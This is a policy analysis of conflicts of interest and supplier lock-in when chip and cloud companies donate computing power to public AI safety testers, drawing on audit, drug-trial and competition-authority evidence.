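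The best argument for donated computing power is that research grants rarely pay for large experiments. A team that trains models on 64 GPUs for 90 days uses about 138,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about £415,000 at an assumed £3 an hour. If the Alignment Project's average award of £450,000 was all cash, a team with that award would have only about £35,000 left for salaries. With donated GPUs, it could spend the grant on people and still run the experiment.

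Demand is also high. The Alignment Project funded only about 7% of its applicants, although it probably rejected many for reasons unrelated to money. If outside researchers cannot run large experiments, most of that work will take place inside the companies that build the models. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at the company, said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Donated computing power can help such teams to exist, though they depend on the industry for part of their work.

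The main objection is that credits favour research that can use them. For example, two of the Alignment Project's first grants support work with very different computing needs. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are doing largely theoretical work on how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing a training method intended to make a model's behaviour more predictable, and they need to try it at a meaningful scale. Free GPUs would help the Stanford team far more than the economists, regardless of the merits of each project.

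The type of credit also affects what researchers can study. AWS credits can pay for retraining an open-weight model, but API credits normally buy only a model's answers. Those are enough to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but not to look inside the model for the cause. OpenAI's gift of API credits to NAIRR therefore mainly supports safety research that tests the outputs of OpenAI's own models.

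Some donors also choose the research subject. Anthropic reserved its NAIRR contribution for climate research, and Nvidia has limited its UK pledge to the safety and security of agents. Both subjects are reasonable, but researchers tend to adjust their plans to the resources on offer, so a large gift can draw them away from other questions even if no one rejects a proposal.

A scheme can reduce this effect by mixing its sources of support. The Alignment Project offers cash as well as credits, so it can fund economists and mathematicians. NAIRR has many suppliers as well as federal supercomputers, so a researcher who does not want to use one company's products may find an alternative. Nvidia's pledge has neither advantage, because it consists entirely of computing power from companies that use its chips. Researchers will need to find money for salaries elsewhere. BOLD and SOFAIR have up to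 £60 million from the government, but a small university group with no grant may be unable to use the free GPUs.

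## Conflicts of interest and what is known about their effects

Several companies that give computing power to public testers also own shares in the developers whose models those testers examine. Anthropic published figures for these holdings in November 2026, in the prospectus it had to issue when it first sold shares to the public. The figures for OpenAI are rougher because they come from announcements and press reports.

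| Supplier | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | about 5% |
| Google | 13.4% | none reported |
| Microsoft | under 0.6% bought in November; total not stated | 27%, or about 23% after later investments |
| Nvidia | about 0.9% bought in November; total not stated | roughly 3% |

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Anthropic's founders keep control because Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock. Amazon also holds notes that it can exchange for shares, which would raise its stake to 23.6%. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that seven chip and cloud companies agreed to buy $26 billion of the non-voting stock. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, leaving $6 billion for Microsoft and four others. Nvidia had already agreed in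 November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, so their total stakes are probably larger than the table shows.

*Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at 27%. That figure may be out of date, because OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Issuing that many new shares would have reduced a 27% stake to about 23%. Amazon had paid in full by July and held roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. At the same price, Nvidia's $30 billion would buy about 3%.

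In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) calls these stakes hedges, meaning they pay off if a company's own AI work falls behind. The stakes are also far larger than anything the companies give to public testing. Amazon's Anthropic shares were worth about $161 billion at the November price. A 1% fall would cost Amazon $1.6 billion, roughly 250 times the value of the AWS credits in the Alignment Project. A worrying result from a government test could plausibly cause such a fall if it delayed a major release.

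The developers are also important customers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts all of Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion, or about 11%, of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

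Anthropic owes Google and Amazon the promised amounts whether or not it uses the machines, so a poor test result would not reduce those amounts unless Anthropic ran short of money. Cloud companies also earn income that depends on demand for Anthropic's models. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their marketplaces, and they keep a fee on those sales. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

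Nvidia's position is different because it finances many of its own customers. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier, and its credit guarantees have reached $118 billion. An analyst quoted in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) called the company "double exposed", since a slump would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia had cut its financial backing for OpenAI from $250 billion to under $120 billion, but it could still lose a great deal if OpenAI gets into trouble.

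Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

### Suppliers' own models and safety products

Google sells Gemini, Amazon sells Nova, and Microsoft and Nvidia also build models. Their interest in a test therefore depends on whether it compares models or examines a risk they all share. Suppose a government comparison moved $100 of profit from Anthropic to Google's Gemini business. Google would gain $100 and lose about $13 through its Anthropic shares, plus some cloud fees. If a test made customers distrust every advanced model, Google would lose money on both Gemini and its Anthropic shares. Google therefore has reason to welcome a test that ranks Gemini first, and to dislike one whose results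 suggest that the whole industry is moving too fast.

Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing open-weight models and data sets, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Evaluators often download both from the site, so the purchase would give Nvidia a role in testing beyond making the chips.

In late September 2026, Nvidia and more than 100 partners launched an open platform for AI agent safety (Daws, 2026, *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform*). It relies on runtime sandboxing, which limits what an agent can reach while it works, and hardware monitoring, which tracks activity at the machine level. About two weeks later, Nvidia made its pledge to UK researchers, some of whom will work with its agent-security products.

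A company that sells protection may benefit from a test result that shows danger. Nvidia, for example, could benefit from a finding that agents are dangerous but that good containment controls them. It would benefit less from a finding that agents routinely escape containment, or that developers must solve the problem during training.

### Suppliers' interests in regulation

Governments use test results when they write rules, and some of those rules affect suppliers' sales. US controls on exporting advanced chips to China are the clearest example. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from computing chips for Chinese data centres, so looser controls could bring in new business. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a lobbying effort worth nearly $10.5 million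 to protect sales to China. He worked through the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, so the figure is not Nvidia's own spending. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) found that the filings matched only part of this account, but that Nvidia's own lobbying reports name bills on chips.

The dispute over export controls is still active. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that Congress has questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the controls. MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* adds that Democrats, who take over both houses in January, are investigating the company's Chinese sales and how the government licensed them. Government tests of Chinese models, such as the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, can be used as evidence in this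 dispute. If a model does well, one side can argue that the controls have failed and the other that they should be tighter, so it is hard to predict which result would suit Nvidia.

Cloud companies have more at stake in computing thresholds and customer checks. Under a computing threshold, legal duties apply once a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Customer checks would require cloud companies to identify who rents their chips. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies also keep records of large customers' computing use, verify certain activities and, in some cases, cut off customers that break the rules. They acknowledge that this could make it harder for US companies to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. A safety institute's research on whether thresholds identify dangerous models could therefore affect the costs of the cloud company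 that supplies it.

Suppliers do not all want the same rules. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) supported customer checks and licences for highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Rules like these cost every provider money, but a large company can absorb the expense more easily than a small competitor. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) opposed building remote controls into chips. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon backed a bill, which Nvidia opposed, to make chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones.

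*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The total does not show what each company lobbied for, and POGO notes that some favour more oversight.

### How an interest could change a result

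A supplier could affect a test before any measurements are made by influencing the choice of question. Few cloud companies have a commercial reason to pay for research on whether stricter customer checks would prevent misuse of rented chips. If nobody else funds that research, regulators will have less evidence for such checks, even if every study that is done is honest.

Conflicts of interest can also affect which systems are tested. A company that offers early access to its own product makes that product easier to test than a competitor's, as happened in Singapore's trial of a Google agent. The public then learns more about the company's faults, but also sees its product treated as the standard example.

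How rigorous a test is depends partly on computing power. Short test runs tend to underestimate what models can do, so a supplier that provided too few GPU hours could make a model look less capable without changing the test questions. Giving testers little time with a model before its release, or leaving on default filters that block harmful prompts, can have the same effect.

After testing, a supplier may have a right to read a draft, remove commercial secrets or delay publication. A supplier that helps write the report can also influence the wording. For example, it could propose writing that the agent "sometimes disclosed personal data" and leaving out that this happened in 30% of trials, which a buyer would need to know to judge the risk.

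Fear of losing support could affect a testing institute's decisions even if the supplier does nothing. An institute that relies on one company for most of its GPUs might avoid a question that would embarrass the company, or soften its summary, because the agreement is due for renewal. This would leave no record, since nobody would have to ask for it.

The legal route for the support determines which of these openings exist. The table gives inferences from each route's usual terms, and individual agreements may be stricter or looser.

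| Route | Choice of question or system | Severity | Publication | Fear of losing support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of any kind | Little influence, unless the supplier also controls model access | Price and service limits | Confidentiality terms | Low during the contract |
| Free supply through a contractor | Favours the tools on the platform | Session limits and quotas | Depends on terms between the companies | High |
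| Compute credits | Favours GPU-heavy work; donor may restrict the subject | Size and expiry of the credits | Little, unless the terms require review | High near renewal |
| Pooled fund | Through priorities or scoring of applications | Little, if the grant is cash | Depends on the fund's rules | Lower for researchers than for organisers |
| Consortium | Through working groups | Through comments on draft methods | Through comments on draft reports | Moderate |
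| CRADA | By agreement with the laboratory | Through the joint work plan | Laboratory can withhold some results | Moderate |
| Non-binding memorandum | Through the models or data offered | Through the depth and timing of access | Only if the text allows review | High |

Buying computing power does not remove every risk. A public body that pays Google for GPUs still needs Google's cooperation to test an unreleased Gemini model, so it may negotiate its bill and its access to the model with the same company.

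### Evidence from factory audits

The best experimental evidence on paying inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years. The new system had four parts:

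- Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59%. Many of the readings they reported were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution modestly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

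Those percentages do not apply to AI testing. In Gujarat the inspected company hired its inspector, whereas neither Google nor Anthropic hires AISI. The closest parallel is the private market that Singapore is building, where a company may pay the firm that tests its product. In Gujarat, a second team could also measure the same physical quantity again. An AI evaluation often has no agreed true value, so a distorted result would be harder to expose.

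The trial shows that control over money and appointments can corrupt a measurement that looks technical, and that new arrangements can largely fix the problem. It cannot establish which of the four changes accounted for most of the improvement, because the plants received them all together. A testing body that copied only the central fund might not get the same benefit.

### Evidence from drug research

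Pharmaceutical companies often pay for trials of their own products. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that assembles medical evidence. The papers compared studies sponsored by drug and medical device makers with studies that had other funding.

Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than independent studies to find that a product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (95% confidence interval 19% to 51%), and their conclusions matched their results less often.

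These comparisons are observational, and companies may simply sponsor trials of more promising drugs. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard measures of quality and were better at blinding, which means hiding who received which treatment, so obviously careless methods do not explain the difference. A sponsor can get a favorable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak competitor or one given at an unsuitable dose.

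An AI evaluation can be technically careful and still address a question that suits the company involved. The size of the sponsorship effect in drug trials is less relevant to AI testing, because a drug company typically sponsors a trial of its own product and may design the study and hold the data, while a cloud company that gives credits to a university has much less control. Google's role in the Singapore agent trial is closer to a drug company's, since Google helped design and report a trial of its own product.

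### Evidence from AI research

Studies of AI research have measured how common company funding is, but not whether it changes test results. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined computer scientists at four leading universities. Of those whose funding they could identify, 52% had received money from large technology companies. Among researchers who had published on AI ethics, the share was 58%.

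*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two major conferences. The share with company ties, through funding or an author's job, rose from 45% in 2008–09 to 79% in 2018–19. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) covered about 49,800 conference papers. It found that industry-funded papers increasingly cited each other and cited unfunded work less. This fits the concern that company money affects which questions researchers discuss, but companies may also choose to fund researchers who already work on those questions.

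Two disputes over private benchmarks relate more directly to AI testing. In the first, Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for its mathematics test, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's contract had barred it from disclosing the relationship until around the time OpenAI announced a record score. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that the score was false. The secrecy was still damaging because readers could not take the relationship into account.

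The other case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many scores makes a model look better than it is, even if every score is accurate. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta. Neither benchmark belonged to a government, and in both cases the company acted as a developer, not a chip supplier.

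### No documented case in a public AI test

No published case shows a chip or cloud company altering the result of a government AI test. Existing warnings are general. In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud company Civo, warned against foreign technology companies that "exert undue influence" over national data. He gave no example, and his company competes with those he criticised.

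The closest known incidents to a company influencing test results involve access and settings. In a safety trial in Singapore, Google's default filters blocked some of the prompts, apparently by accident, and the partners reported it. Time magazine reported in August 2025 that Google had given AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model. AISI therefore couldn't look for problems before the public used it, but there is no sign that Google changed AISI's findings. Google made that decision as the model's developer, and could have done so without a cloud business.

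The lack of cases is only weak evidence that influence is rare. Researchers uncovered the false reports in Gujarat by remeasuring the same chimneys, and Cochrane could compare thousands of published studies. Public AI tests are few, and outsiders usually cannot repeat them on the same unreleased model. A question that an institute never asked would not appear in any comparison. However, government testers have published serious faults in major companies' products, which would be surprising if suppliers routinely controlled the results.

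### Arguments for accepting the support

Suppliers can lose heavily from unsafe AI. If an agent running on Amazon's machines attacked a hospital, Amazon could face lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. An accident that reduced demand for AI would hurt both Nvidia's sales and its investments. These companies therefore have good reasons to want tests that find dangerous faults early. But a delayed release costs a supplier money now, whereas an accident may never happen, and other companies and the public would bear much of the harm if it did.

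Competition among funders can also limit their influence. If AWS tried to steer the Alignment Project towards its own products, OpenAI and Microsoft would have reason to object. But Amazon and Microsoft both own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the funders less independent of each other. Competition also does little to limit influence when all the funders want the same thing, such as a higher computing threshold.

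Competing sponsors' biases also do not cancel out when each sponsor pays for its own study. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly. Companies had sponsored 33 of the 42 reports, and in 90% of the sponsored trials the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. Rivals are more likely to check each other in a shared programme, where they have to agree on the method beforehand.

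The most practical argument for accepting company support is that refusing it could mean less testing. A university team may have no other way to run a large experiment, and a study with a declared sponsor is usually more useful than no study. This argument is strong for research that involves training models but weaker for routine government evaluations, which are often cheap enough for governments to buy. A government could pay for its most sensitive tests itself and accept donated computing power for general research, although longer tasks would make this arrangement more expensive.

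### Safeguards and whether they cover gifts

Recusal means that a person with an interest in a decision steps aside from it. It can work for gifts as well as purchases because it applies to the person, not the contract. In the United States, criminal law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that would affect their own finances, whether their agency bought its computers or was given them. British civil servants must also not let private interests influence their work. But recusal cannot deal with an institution's dependence on a company. If an institute needs AWS credits to operate, every employee has an indirect interest in keeping AWS satisfied, and they cannot all step aside.

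The *Procurement Act 2023* is stricter about purchases than the gift rules are about donations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to identify personal, professional or financial conflicts among the people who can influence a purchase, including ministers. If a conflict would give a supplier an unfair advantage that the body cannot prevent, it must exclude that supplier. The body must also prepare a conflicts assessment and keep it under review.

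These duties have two large gaps. First, they do not apply to a truly free supply, which the Act does not cover and which is subject instead to the Treasury's more general rules on propriety. Second, they concern the fairness of the purchase, so they cover conflicts on the buyer's side. Amazon's shares in Anthropic would not normally count as a conflict, even if the government bought Amazon's GPUs specifically to test Claude. The buyer would have to deal with that interest through the contract, for example by barring Amazon from seeing or commenting on results.

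US rules on organisational conflicts of interest address the problem more directly. They apply when a contractor's other business could impair its objectivity, when it could write the ground rules for work it later wants to win, or when it has unfair access to information. A company generally cannot evaluate its own products or a competitor's for the government without safeguards. The rules would plainly matter if CAISI paid Google to compare Gemini with Claude. They fit less well when Google only rents out machines, because it is not evaluating anything. They also govern only contracts, so they cover neither a gift of GPUs nor a CRADA, which has its own rules on staff conduct.

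An independent panel can allocate any gift if the donor agrees. The donor promises a fixed amount of computing power, and people with no ties to the donor choose the projects. The Alignment Project's separate panel came close to this, although its original guidance also let funders score applications. A scheme like NAIRR could still draw on the expertise of the companies' engineers by having them advise only on technical fit, after the panel has ranked the proposals on merit.

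Pooling money breaks the link between a donor and a particular study. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has used this model since 1980. About half its core funding comes from the US environmental regulator and half from vehicle makers. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Many in industry had challenged the original findings, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. This shows that a body with half its money from industry can publish results unwelcome to industry, though one case does not prove that pooling always works.

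Computing power is harder to pool than cash, because AWS credits work only on AWS. An organiser could still ask several cloud companies for credits and decide at random which company hosts each test. It could also copy Gujarat's repeat measurements by rerunning a sample of tests on machines it has bought or rented elsewhere. Repeating one run in ten would add about a tenth to the cost of the runs, before staff time. The reruns would catch problems with a supplier's machines or settings, but not a poor choice of question.

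None of these measures helps much if the donor can stop giving whenever it likes. A binding commitment for several years would reduce the pressure this creates, especially if the donor had to give a year's notice before ending it. The public body could also require donors to declare their shares in developers, and could publish the declaration with each result. UK gift rules do not require this, but a department can make it a condition of accepting the computing power.

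## Dependence on one supplier and the cost of leaving

A supplier's threat to withdraw support has little force if the testing body can easily switch to another supplier. Suppose switching to a rival would cost the body C once and save it S a year, and the body expects to need the service for T more years. Switching saves money overall only if S × T is greater than C. If C is greater, the body is locked in, meaning it stays despite the better offer. The current supplier can therefore charge up to C ÷ T a year more than the rival without losing the customer.

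Annual budgets make teams more dependent on their supplier. A team with one year of funding has to recover the whole cost of switching in that year, so it will put up with a much worse deal than a team with five years of funding.

### What a testing body pays to move

Cloud companies normally let data in free and charge an egress fee to send it out. AWS's standard price list has long started at 9 US cents a gigabyte, falling to 5 cents for the largest volumes. For most testing this is a small expense. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so sending them out would cost about $90. If the model is public, a testing body could download it again instead. Egress fees matter more to a body that stores hundreds of fine-tuned models or copies of simulated computers.

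Changing the software usually costs more. A program that needs only a Linux machine with a GPU can run on almost any cloud. But a testing body also needs login controls, databases and logging, and each cloud company sells its own versions of these. Engineers have to adapt any code that relies on Amazon's versions before it will work with Microsoft's. They need to be especially careful with the access rules, because a mistake could let an AI agent reach real systems during a test.

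CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for GPUs, can make a tester dependent on Nvidia but not on a particular cloud, since AWS, Microsoft and Google all rent out Nvidia GPUs. Programs written directly in CUDA run only on Nvidia's chips unless someone converts them. Most AI researchers work in PyTorch, a free framework that also supports chips from AMD and Google, so a standard test of an open-weight model may need few changes to run on those chips. A project with its own CUDA routines for faster training could need months of work. A firm that uses AI Enterprise, the Nvidia software in the FCA's sandbox, would have to replace that too.

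After a move to a new cloud, staff have to learn the system and security specialists have to check it. Find a Tender lists a £150,000 contract for testers to try to break into up to 20 AISI applications a year. The testers had to follow CHECK, a government-backed standard for this work. Passing an earlier test is weak evidence that the same application is secure on a new cloud, where the settings and access rules are different.

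A testing body that changes supplier may also be unable to compare new results with old ones. Different chips and software can round numbers differently, so the same model occasionally produces a different word. In a long agent run, one different word can change the actions that follow. Faster machines also let an agent do more before a time limit. The body can measure these effects by repeating a sample of old tests on both systems, but only while it still has access to the models, and developers may have withdrawn older private ones.

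### A worked example

A hypothetical institute rents 64 GPUs all year at an assumed £3 an hour each, or about £1.68 million a year. A rival supplier offers the same GPUs for 20% less, which would save about £336,000 a year. The table shows the estimated cost of moving, using an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

| Cost of moving | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out 500 terabytes | £0 with a fee waiver, about £22,000 without | AWS's standard list prices |
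| Changing the software | £200,000 | Assumed: four engineers for six months, at £100,000 a year each |
| Training | £38,000 | Assumed: ten people for two weeks at the same rate |
| Security tests of ten applications | £75,000 | AISI's contract price, assuming it covers 20 applications in one year |
| Repeating old tests on ten models | £60,000 | 780 runs per model at AISI's average of about $10 |
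| Running both systems for a month | £140,000 | Assumed: one extra month at the old price |

With the fee waived, moving costs about £513,000 in total, and the savings cover that after about 18 months. An institute with three years of funding would save a net £496,000 by moving, but one with a single year would lose £177,000. The three-year institute's current supplier could charge about £171,000 a year more than the rival, or 10% of the current bill, before moving would save the institute money.

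The egress fee makes little difference here, as paying it would delay the break-even point by less than a month. The engineers' time is the largest and least certain cost. If AI coding agents halved the work of changing the software, the institute would save £100,000, more than four times the egress fee.

Smaller bodies are worse off because many of these costs do not shrink with the number of GPUs. An institute with eight GPUs would save only £42,000 a year. If it needed the same software changes, training and tests, recovering the cost would take more than nine years.

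### The bill after free credits

While a team has free credits, switching to a rival can't save it money. In the meantime, the team may build its software around the donor's services, which raises the cost of leaving. When the credits run out, the price rises from zero to what the supplier charges paying customers.

An Alignment Project team could use an average share of the AWS credits to run three GPUs for a year. A second year would cost about £79,000 at £3 per GPU per hour. Switching to a rival that charged 20% less would save about £16,000, but the move would cost about £17,000 if it took an engineer two months. A team with only one more year of funding would therefore stay with AWS. Google's free three-month sandboxes in Singapore gave participants a similar incentive to stay. Teams whose projects end when the credits run out don't have this incentive.

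Software licences can have the same effect. Nvidia has listed AI Enterprise at $4,500 per GPU a year, so a start-up that left a sandbox with a product running on eight GPUs could have to pay $36,000 a year for the software alone.

Public schemes also set expiry dates. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, lets applicants request 10,000 GPU hours on a national machine. UKRI says they must use the hours within three months and receive no money with them. The allocation is enough to run four or five GPUs continuously over that period. An expiry date keeps scarce machines from standing idle, so it is not in itself evidence of a sales strategy. But a cloud company, unlike a public funder, has a paid service to sell the researcher afterwards. A testing body can protect itself by agreeing the later price before it accepts credits and by setting aside money for moving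 to another supplier.

### What the competition authorities found

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition was not working well. Microsoft and AWS each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) based its finding of market power partly on those shares. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. This does not prove lock-in, since satisfied customers also stay, but many customers told the CMA that the costs of moving or of using several clouds outweighed the benefits.

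The CMA identified egress fees, technical differences between clouds and a lack of transferable staff skills as barriers to switching providers. It estimated that UK customers would pay about £500 million a year too much if prices were 5% above a competitive level, though this figure is an illustration and not a measured overcharge.

These findings may overstate the difficulty of switching for a testing body that mainly rents GPUs. The CMA found that few customers, mostly AI developers, rented GPUs, so its switching figure mainly describes ordinary business computing. A batch of test runs is probably easier to move than a company's payroll and customer records.

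The CMA accepted that smaller cloud providers might be unable to match the credits large companies offer. It did not think credits were currently harming competition, though they could if their value grew or their scope changed. This finding concerns the market as a whole, so credits could still make an individual research team dependent on its provider.

The CMA's inquiry group recommended investigating whether AWS and Microsoft should have "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose voluntary commitments instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out the main changes for UK customers:

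- AWS and Microsoft waive egress fees for customers who switch, even if they move only one service.
- Customers have at least 180 days to complete the move. Microsoft previously allowed 60 days and AWS 90.
- Customers who use several clouds at once pay no more than cost for transfers between them.
- The companies connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

Some of Microsoft's new terms cover only services in its UK data centres, so a British institute that rented GPUs abroad would need to check whether it qualified.

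Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the deal "a perfectly sensible and pragmatic approach" in The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Tech Policy Press's *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation* notes that the commitments are not binding, although the companies are writing the egress terms into customers' contracts. It also reports smaller providers' complaints that public buyers do not always put contracts out to fair tender.

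*Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) argues that ending egress fees does little for competition, and that lawmakers should address how large cloud companies bundle their products. The worked example supports the first point for a testing body. The CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* is more cautious. It suggests that some customers do not call the fees decisive because they also face other barriers, but that the fees may still have affected their decisions.

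The CMA checked progress in October and wants AWS and Microsoft to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation. In November it asked developers about access controls and Kubernetes, a free system for running software across many machines (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026). Testing bodies use both, so progress here could save them more than the fee waiver.

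The CMA has also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software and expects to decide by February 2027. Its cloud investigation found that Microsoft charged AWS and Google more for some software than it charged certain customers on its own cloud. This could make some AI testing cost more on a rival's cloud, because a hacking evaluation that simulates an office network may need dozens of Windows machines.

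EU customers have stronger legal rights. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, providers can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. The provider must normally complete the switch within 30 days after the notice period, or within seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027, providers can charge no more for switching than it costs them, and from that date they can't charge for it at all. Providers of basic infrastructure must also take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results on the new service.

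The Data Act's switching rules do not cover trial versions that a provider supplies for a limited time for testing and evaluation. They might therefore not apply to an EU agency with early access to an unfinished product, as Singapore's agencies had with Google's browser agent. The Act also does not remove the need to retrain staff, and it does not restore access to a model that a developer has withdrawn.

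On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated AWS and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. The designation places further duties on the companies, which have six months to comply. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites the services' proprietary technical features as an obstacle to switching.

The French competition authority was more worried about credits than the CMA was. In a 2023 opinion on cloud computing, it warned that the largest companies could offer start-ups far more credits than smaller rivals could match. A 2024 French law limits such credits to a maximum of one year and bans providers from attaching exclusivity conditions to them. A short limit gives customers less time to become dependent on a provider, but it also means they have to start paying sooner.

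A second French opinion, on generative AI, raised concerns in June 2024 about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. It also supported public supercomputers as an alternative to the large clouds. The British commitments and the Data Act help customers change clouds, but they would do little to help them replace Nvidia's chips.

### Portable software and several suppliers

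AISI has reduced part of the cost of leaving with Inspect, its free, open-source software for running evaluations. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them and a way to score the answers. The tester selects the model separately, so the same test can run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or on an open-weight model on the tester's own GPUs. Many other organisations use Inspect, so a new employee may already know it.

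Inspect also keeps an agent's working environment separate from the test. An evaluator can run that environment on a local computer or on a Kubernetes cluster, which most clouds offer. This could considerably reduce the £200,000 software cost in the worked example. It would not remove the security checks, the month of double running or the need to repeat old tests. Inspect does not make a custom CUDA program run on AMD's chips.

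An institute can also use several suppliers at once. If it regularly runs a tenth of its tests on a second cloud, its engineers find portability problems early and its staff keep up their skills. It can also move tests there during an outage or a dispute. But it has to secure two systems and may lose a volume discount. The CMA found that even large customers with several clouds generally spent most of their money with one provider.

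The way the UK government buys cloud services partly discourages this kind of split. Crown Commercial Service, a central purchasing body, has negotiated shared terms with AWS under the One Government Value Agreement. One three-year order under it, listed on Contracts Finder (2025), is worth £7.8 million. Buying through one agreement can get departments better terms, but it also makes AWS the easy choice for the next project. The CMA says it will work with the government on competition in cloud procurement.

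### Publicly owned machines

A government that owns its computers avoids egress fees and the risk that a cloud company will end a free offer. In the UK, the AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, which has 5,444 H100 GPUs according to the government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025). Isambard-AI and Dawn, a machine in Cambridge, made up the resource's £300 million first phase.

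EuroHPC, an EU public partnership, buys supercomputers jointly with member states. It has also set up AI Factories, centres that give companies and researchers access to these machines and support in using them. The table combines the UK government's funding figure for Isambard-AI with the contract values that EuroHPC announced.

| Machine | Builder | Published cost | Maker of the AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
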